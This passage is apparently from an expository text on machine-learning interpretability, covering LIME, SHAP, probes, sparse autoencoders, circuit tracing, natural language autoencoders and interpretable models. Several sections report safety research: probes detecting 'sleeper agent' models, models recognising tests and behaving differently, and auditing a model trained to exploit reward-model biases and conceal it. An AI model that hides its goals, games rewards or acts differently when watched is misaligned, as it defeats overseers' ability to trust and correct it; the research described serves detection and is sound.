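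3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are present, with only a few coefficients (ten, in one of their examples) allowed to differ from zero.

Fitting the linear model minimises the sum, over all copies, of weight × (network's output − linear model's output)², and its coefficients are the scores. If the network has diagnosed a patient with flu, the result might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

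The user has to choose the width σ, which determines how far the neighbourhood extends. For the shop, if we "remove" a feature by setting it to zero, there are four possible copies. Profit is 2 with both features, 3 with income alone, and 0 in the other two cases. We can fit the linear model to these four points with different weights:

| Neighbourhood | Income | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide: all four copies count equally | 2.5 | −0.5 |
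| Medium: each removal halves a copy's weight | 2.33 | −0.67 |
| Very narrow: copies with two removals hardly count | 2 | −1 |

The narrowest fit gives the effect of removing one feature at a time, and the widest happens to match the Shapley values. The method does not determine which width is right.

A linear fit may also be poor at any width. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain this model, since the colour covers the whole picture. They suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a neighbourhood may lie entirely in a flat region. In their saturated example, a linear model fitted to values of x between 1.5 and 2.5 has a slope of 0, the same as the gradient.

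Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected LIME with Shapley values. They showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values exactly if a copy with s of the n features present has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. With four features, the weight is ¼ for copies with one or three features present and ⅛ for copies with two. For copies with all the features or none, it is infinite, which forces the linear model to match those outputs exactly and makes the scores add up. Lundberg and Lee call the scores SHAP values and this way of estimating them Kernel SHAP. In practice it uses a sample of the possible copies, because their number doubles with every extra feature.

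SHAP usually compares an input with a set of examples instead of one baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over those examples. For a linear model whose features are independent, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

### Correlated inputs and impossible combinations

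A method that uses a set of examples must still have a way to choose values for a removed feature. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's output over examples that match the input on the remaining features. Such examples can be scarce, so their practical methods usually draw the missing values from the data without regard to the remaining features. The two approaches agree if the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

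Suppose a network recognises every cat and ignores the coloured patch. We treat the animal and the patch as two features and explain the network's output of 1 for a cat with a red patch. The average output is 0.5, since half the pictures show cats. Among pictures with a red patch, it is 0.95, because 95% of them show cats. If we fill in missing values from pictures that match the known feature, the patch adds 0.45 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.225. The animal's score is 0.275. The patch gets 45% of the credit even though the network doesn't use it. If we instead draw the missing values independently of the known feature, the patch gets 0 and the animal gets 0.5.

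Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the method that uses matching examples also gave scores to the other seven. Someone checking a model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that it relies on a feature it never uses.

Independent draws have the opposite weakness, because they create combinations that never occur. The previous section described a dataset in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so that 2x₁ and 100x₁ − 98x₂ fit it equally well. If both features are 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half, the scores at (1, 1) are:

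| Model | Independent draws: x₁, x₂ | Matching examples: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 100x₁ − 98x₂ | 50, −49 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The scores of 50 and −49 describe the formula correctly, but they depend on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Matching examples give both models the same scores because the models behave identically on the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers disagree about which approach to prefer. Independent draws seem more useful for finding shortcuts, since a shortcut does harm when features that used to occur together no longer do. But a network's output for an input unlike anything in its training data may be arbitrary, and the scores then mix such outputs with the network's normal behaviour.

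LIME has this problem too, because it also alters features independently. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) notes that either method might, for example, invent a 17-year-old with a doctorate when explaining a model trained on census records. Patel lists this as a limitation but doesn't measure how much such invented people affect the scores. The experiment tested another routine choice, whether to give the model a person's exact age or an age group.

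The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Patel left the trained model unchanged but replaced each age with the midpoint of its group, using three, five or ten groups of equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. SHAP and LIME then explained the predictions for 120 people. Both methods rely on random sampling, so Patel also reran them with nothing changed to see how much the age scores moved by chance. The table gives the median change in the age score due to grouping, divided by the median change due to chance:

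| Age groups | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The predictions hardly changed, with at most 5.8% of people moving to the other side of the $50,000 line. But depending on the grouping, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by more than chance would normally explain. The median change was about 2 percentage points of probability with three groups of equal width, but only about 0.1 points with ten groups. The three most important features usually stayed the same.

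These changes don't mean that SHAP malfunctioned, because Patel proves that grouping the ages is equivalent, for SHAP, to explaining the same model for a slightly different person against a slightly different set of examples. With three groups of equal width, for example, a 20-year-old becomes a 29-year-old. LIME's smaller response isn't clearly an advantage, because its scores varied more from run to run and its linear model typically accounted for only about 55% of the local variation in the forest's output. Patel suggests repeating the experiment with a method that accounts for the links between features, to test whether SHAP and LIME differ because of the combinations of feature values they create. The results cover one feature of one dataset and no neural network, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

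### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may have little use for a list of scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the decision. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change to the input that produces the other decision. It doesn't require a baseline or an account of the model's inner workings.

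Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision requires a way to measure the size of a change. Suppose a bank lends only to shops with a taxable profit of at least 3. The shop in our example, with a profit of 2, could raise its income by 1, cut its costs by 1, or raise its income by 0.5 and cut its costs by 0.5. If we add up the changes, all three options have size 1. If we measure the straight-line distance, the third option is the smallest, at √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The bank could truthfully give any of the three as the explanation. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several and taking into account what the person can change, since some inputs, such as age, are outside their control.

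A counterfactual describes how the model's decision would change, but making the same change in real life may have other effects. The £45,000 figure assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same, whereas a better-paid job may also mean a new career. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest calculating such changes together. An applicant may also change an input, and with it the decision, without changing what the lender cares about, like the applicants in the first section who improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit. A counterfactual that recommended this would be true of the model and useful to the applicant, but a developer should read it as a sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

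The smallest change to a picture that alters a network's answer is often useless as an explanation, because many networks change their answer after an alteration too slight for anyone to see. The developer has to restrict the search to changes that mean something to a person, such as recolouring a whole region. In the patch network, turning the corner from red to blue would change "cat" to "dog" while the animal stayed the same. That would be strong evidence of the shortcut, but the search can find it only if recolouring the corner is one of the changes it tries.

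## How can the inside of a network be read?

The patch network's developer might learn from attribution scores that the corner of a picture mattered, but not how the network represented it. The network could have represented it as "red", "red patch in the corner" or "cat". To find out, she has to study the network's activations. Some methods check the activations for one concept she has in mind. More ambitious methods try to list everything a layer represents, follow a computation from start to finish, or describe activations in ordinary sentences.

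### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. The network itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations in one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists pair by pair and adds up the results, and p is the probability that the input has the property.

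To test whether a layer records the colour of the patch, the developer could run 2,000 pictures through the network, train the probe on the activations from 1,500 of them and test it on the other 500. If half the patches are red, guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy of 99% would mean that a weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts the colour. Developers keep probes small because a large classifier could itself compute the colour from any layer that still holds most of the pixel values.

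A probe can learn a shortcut too. In the original collection, a probe for "red patch" would score 95% by detecting only whether the animal was a cat. The developer can prevent this by using equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and colour.

Even a well-made probe shows only that the network contains the information. The network may record the colour of the grass behind a dog without any later layer using it. This limitation doesn't matter if the probe is only used as an alarm. In 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide dangerous behaviour, were about to behave dangerously.

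To test whether the network uses a concept, the developer can represent the concept as a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations. The simplest way is to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations average (3, 1) for red patches and (1, 1) for blue ones. The vector for "red instead of blue" is then (2, 0). If the slopes of the "cat" score with respect to the two activations are 0.5 and −0.2, moving from blue to red raises the score by about 2 × 0.5 = 1. The developer can also steer the network, which means adding the vector to the activations while it runs, and see whether the answer changes.

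Steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions, that a longer vector means more of the concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives counterexamples to the last two claims. One vector steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

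One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt found them by optimisation instead of averaging real activations. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, and that optimised vectors steer better than averages. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that ordinary concept vectors behave this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. Still, a developer who has tested a vector at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength will produce more of the same effect.

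### Sparse autoencoders

A developer who never suspected the patch would never train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder, the second network that researchers train to undo superposition, needs no such suspicion. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few internal features from a large dictionary, and it has two parts:

encoder: f = max(0, W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

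Here x is the list of activations, f records how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one entry. In the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues tested, f was eight times as long as x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active entry. The directions have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making f tiny and the directions very long.

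Suppose an activation is the sum of four perpendicular dictionary directions with strengths 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. If a direction has true strength s and estimated strength f, it adds (s − f)² + λf to the loss. Raising f toward s reduces the reconstruction error, (s − f)², but increases the sparsity penalty, λf. Their sum is smallest when f = s − λ/2, or when f = 0 if s is below λ/2.

| λ | Values of f | Active entries | Error, as a share of the squared length of x |
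|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 3 | 3% |
| 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 34% |

A higher λ gives a shorter description, but it drops the weak features and understates the strong ones. Some autoencoders avoid the understatement by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries without penalizing their size. Keeping two here would give 3 and 1 at full strength, with an error of 2%. Both methods require someone to decide how much of the activation to leave unexplained, and a weak feature may be the one that changes the network's answer.

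The sparsity penalty can also distort the dictionary. Suppose "cat" and "Siamese" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 in a picture of a Siamese cat. The penalty is 2λ for using both entries, but about 1.4λ for using one entry that points along the diagonal between them. Training therefore tends to produce a combined "Siamese cat" entry, and the "cat" entry is inactive for Siamese cats. Researchers call this absorption. A developer who used the "cat" entry to find all the cats would miss some without knowing it. Arora and colleagues list absorption among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries, along with splitting, where several entries share one concept.

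The features have no names after training, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which each feature is most active and writes a label. Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, but in each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's output on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features looked as if they might concern blue. A label based on what activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does.

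An autoencoder describes a state but not the step that produced it. Transcoders address this limitation. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so each entry stands for a small piece of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, one entry can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing is a way to find the part of a network that carries out one computation, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The result is often an attribution graph, in which the nodes are neurons or dictionary entries and the arrows show how much one node contributes to another.

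In most language models, every token has a running state that passes through the layers. Each layer first moves information between tokens, a step known as attention, then applies its neurons to each token separately and adds the results to the state. Arora and colleagues traced how such a model continues "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a number to explain, here the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
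2. Run the model on the sentence and treat each nonlinear step as the fixed multiplication that it amounts to for that input. What remains behaves like a chain of weighted sums.
3. Score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the chosen number with respect to that activation. If there is a contrasting sentence, such as "The parent", use the difference between the neuron's two activations instead.
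4. Keep the neurons with the highest scores.
5. Score the connections between them.
6. Test the circuit on the original model, with its nonlinear steps restored.

For step 5, suppose one neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of that activation adds 1.5 to a later neuron whose activation is 4. The earlier neuron supplies 3 of those 4 units. If the later neuron's score is 1.2, the connection gets three quarters of that score, or 0.9.

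Step 2 makes the arithmetic manageable by fixing how much each token attends to the others. As a result, the graph can show what information attention carried, but not why attention was distributed that way.

Because these scores are approximations, the causal test in step 6 matters most. The simplest version switches a component off. Setting its activation to zero can put the model in a state it never normally enters, so researchers often set it to the component's average activation over many sentences instead. They can also swap activations, by recording a component's activation on "The parent" and inserting it while the model processes "The parents". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Swapping is a more specific test than switching the component off, which might disrupt the model's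 processing of the sentence in general.

Arora and colleagues judged whole circuits by two ratios. Let m(all) be the chosen number in the normal model and m(none) its value when every neuron has its average activation:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, where lower is better despite the name. Suppose m(all) is 4 and m(none) is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. The completeness score is needed because a model may have another route to the same answer. A circuit could then score 1 on faithfulness even though the model performs just as well without it.

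Arora and colleagues compared ordinary neurons with sparse autoencoders in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 neurons. They tested four kinds of sentence, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and were as sparse as the autoencoders' circuits.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers built the neuron circuits from the numbers that a layer adds to the running state, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. With Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoders did. The method in steps 2 and 3 removed this difference, and it needed one backward pass instead of the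 ten that Integrated Gradients took.

Arora and colleagues presented the result at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models, with a different set of autoencoders, supported it. All the test sentences were short and followed templates, so longer and messier text could still favour one side. The comparison also counts nodes without measuring how easy they are to understand. Even these small circuits have many connections; starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

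### From Dallas to Austin

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer "Austin" in two ways. It might identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might associate Dallas directly with Austin.

To find out which, Arora and colleagues traced the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. They explained the combined score of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand across their circuits. This left 257 neurons. Each already had a description from an earlier project, in which one language model proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron and a second model tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. The researchers then picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

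| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Phrases about capitals |
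| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | In one case, words ending in "un" |

The order of the neurons across the layers fits the two-step route. The "Dallas" neurons come first and the "Texas" neurons follow. The "say a capital" neurons steer the model towards the right kind of answer, and the "say Austin" neurons act in the last two layers.

To check this, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, which is hard to reconcile with a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their labels, but scaling the "state" group did not change it.

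They then tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on 50 questions of the same form. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

The six groups match those that a 2025 study by Lindsey and others found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. This match is limited evidence, because Arora and colleagues knew those categories when they chose their 23 neurons, and their explanation leaves out the other 234. The steering results are stronger evidence, although the researchers also chose how strongly to steer each group. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach its answer, and weaker evidence that the diagram describes the whole computation. Readers can explore similar graphs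 on Neuronpedia, a public website that includes a Dallas example for the small model Gemma-2-2B.

### Describing activations in words

Reading an attribution graph takes time and some skill, so researchers have also tried to get language models to put activations into words. The oldest of these methods, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer to get the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts a model is reasoning with. Both methods produce single words or tokens but don't show how those words or tokens relate to each other.

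An activation oracle uses sentences to answer questions about a model's activations. It is usually a copy of that model with extra training that lets it take activations as input. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for instance because the original conversation contained an instruction to discuss quantum mechanics. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle can fail to mention a concept that a probe reads easily from the same activations.

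Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with the question. Their method uses two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z of under 500 tokens, and the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

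The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, because the verbaliser would produce nonsense if they began as plain copies of the model under study. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

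Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

This loss does not require the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as the reconstructions improved. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Some errors may come from what the verbaliser itself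 learned about the subject in training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) also notes this problem.

These checks work only for claims about the text the model was reading. To test claims about what the model was doing with that text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything more, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked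 only about half the time.

This might only show that adding a vector made from the word "mouse" makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention any number.

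The descriptions have also led to findings that researchers could confirm by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, sometimes before any plausible cue in the prompt, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

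In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the question.

### What the tools are good for

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. For this work, a tool has to outperform simpler methods of doing the same job.

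Sparse autoencoders have often failed that test. Arora and colleagues cite two comparisons from 2025, one led by Kantamneni and one by Wu, as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders. This is unsurprising when the task is to detect a known concept. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary is fixed before anyone chooses a concept to detect. If the dictionary splits the concept among several entries, or has no entry for it, no single entry will detect it well. The comparisons are less relevant when nobody knows which concept to look for.

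Ordinary neurons can be used without labels or a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested them as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by what activated them and by what they added to the model's output. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given a model. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples would therefore probably do better to train a probe, but neurons are an easier starting point for someone who has none.

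Natural language autoencoders are meant for investigators who have only a vague suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. They took the autoencoders' descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test.

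No one can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged.

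Different ways of reading the same activations can also give different accounts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked an activation oracle one general question and compared its answers with the output of a natural language autoencoder. Only a minority of the concepts appeared in both. Monitors that read the oracle's answers were somewhat worse at identifying the true account of what the model was doing than monitors that read the autoencoder's output.

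The most demanding test in Fraser-Taliente's paper was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model with various sets of tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

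Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any set-up. They revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Although both tools were trained only on general text, the comparison was uneven because the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. The choice of layer also affected the results. Natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

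The descriptions gave no advantage when the agent could search only the model's initial training data. It often typed in "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once.

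## Can a network be built to be understandable?

The methods in the last two sections describe a network after training. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should instead build models that people can understand.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is meant to reproduce what a black box does. If the second model always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If the two agree only 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong in hers.

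Even a model that accurately imitates another model's outputs may rely on different inputs. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of the scores, with race among its inputs, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

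This argument works against treating an imitation as a substitute for the original, but it doesn't rule out smaller claims. The claim that painting over the patch lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 50% could never replace the patch network, but it is true, and the developer can confirm it by running the network again. A method that is often wrong can still be useful if its claims are easy to check. Rudin concedes part of this. She describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, a sign of which equipment the hospital had used, and writes that even an "explainable" model would have exposed the problem. Her argument is most convincing when an explanation has to justify a decision about one person, and less so when it gives a developer something to test.

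Rudin's advice also requires that a good interpretable model exists. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suspects that such models are common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably simple. How well this conjecture holds depends on the kind of data and on what counts as interpretable.

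### Additive models

An additive model gives each input feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Suppose a bank's model starts from b = −2, and an applicant's age adds 0.3 and her debts add 1.2. The score is −0.5, which the logistic function turns into a 38% probability of default. Each contribution is read from a curve, and a person can see the whole model by looking at all the curves. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) notes that these models are more accurate than simple linear ones because the curves can have any shape.

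The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used generalized additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees. Neural versions use small networks instead. *Interpretable generalized additive neural networks* (Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues, 2023) adds these networks step by step and reduces training to a series of regularised linear regressions.

A sum of curves cannot represent an input whose effect depends on another input. The shop's taxable profit, max(0, income − costs), is an example, because costs stop mattering once they exceed income. Developers therefore often add terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can view as contour plots. With 20 inputs, there are 190 possible pairs.

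People can see a model's curves and still be unable to judge them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contours from methods such as EBM are often too jagged to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative allows each pair of features only a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

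*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that methods explicitly searching for a compact model took significantly longer to train.

### Concept bottleneck models

An additive model is little help with photographs, since a curve for the brightness of pixel 412 means nothing to anyone. A concept bottleneck model first translates the picture into concepts that people have chosen and labelled. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes it as two functions:

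ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g estimates whether each concept is present in the picture x, and f predicts the answer from those estimates alone. If g misses a bird's red crown, a person can correct that estimate and rerun f.

Somebody has to label the concepts, and the choice of concepts limits the model's accuracy. If two species differ only in the colour of their legs and no concept covers legs, a true bottleneck can't distinguish them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the same point. The loss in accuracy depends on the concepts chosen, so there is no single figure for it.

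High accuracy may not even mean that the concepts were sufficient, because the estimates can carry extra information. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose every cat and dog in the collection has whiskers, so the concept "has whiskers" should be useless for telling them apart. But g could output 0.91 for cats and 0.93 for dogs, and f could check whether the number is above 0.92. A person would read both values as "almost certainly has whiskers" and see nothing wrong.

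*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Y is the right answer, Cᵢ is the true concept and Ĉᵢ is the model's estimate of it. In the whiskers example, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true concept carries no information about the animal and the estimate carries one full bit.

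Training g and f together encourages leakage, because any hidden signal that helps f lowers the loss. Leakage also occurs when g is trained on the concepts first and f is trained afterward, because g's probabilities still carry other information about the picture. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes cases in which uninformative concepts led to high accuracy.

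Leakage can therefore hide a shortcut. The whiskers estimate could encode the colour of the patch as easily as it encodes the animal. Rounding every estimate to yes or no helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), which counts leakage as a form of shortcut learning, reports that a weaker leak remains. Information about the patch could still leak through g's mistakes, if they depend on the patch. Some newer models replace each estimate with a list of numbers to gain accuracy, which makes even more leakage possible.

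Since leakage doesn't lower accuracy, developers have to test for it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's estimates of them. If the second classifier predicts better, the estimates contain information beyond the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. One shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, and the other replaces the estimates with the true values, which should never make the answers worse. The paper's own design passed both tests, but a "label-free" design, which does without human concept labels, leaked strongly.

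### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. The original, ProtoPNet, works as follows, according to *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020):

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of activations in each cell.
2. The model measures the squared distance between each cell and each stored prototype, which is also a list of activations. A small distance means a high similarity.
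3. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.

To show what a prototype stands for, the method finds the patch of a training picture closest to it. The network might classify a bird as a blue jay because its head resembles a patch from one training picture and its wing resembles a patch from another.

*This Looks Like That* (2018), the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, tested it on photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3% of the corresponding ordinary networks' accuracy. Three prototype networks combined reached 91.4%, compared with 92.8% for the best ordinary system in the comparison, but a person would then have to read three sets of prototypes.

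The loss is small partly because most of the network is still a black box. Only the last step is easy to follow, and the similarities between patches come from an ordinary network. A person can see that the network treats two patches as alike, but can't tell whether it is comparing their colour, shape or something invisible to people.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) tested the last possibility by training prototype networks on bird pictures in which JPEG compression, a way of shrinking image files, gave a clue to the species. The table shows their accuracy on test pictures with and without the same compression. The last column shows the accuracy of networks of the same design trained on normal pictures.

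| Underlying network | Trained with clue, tested with it | Trained with clue, tested without it | Trained and tested without clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 75.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 79.58% |
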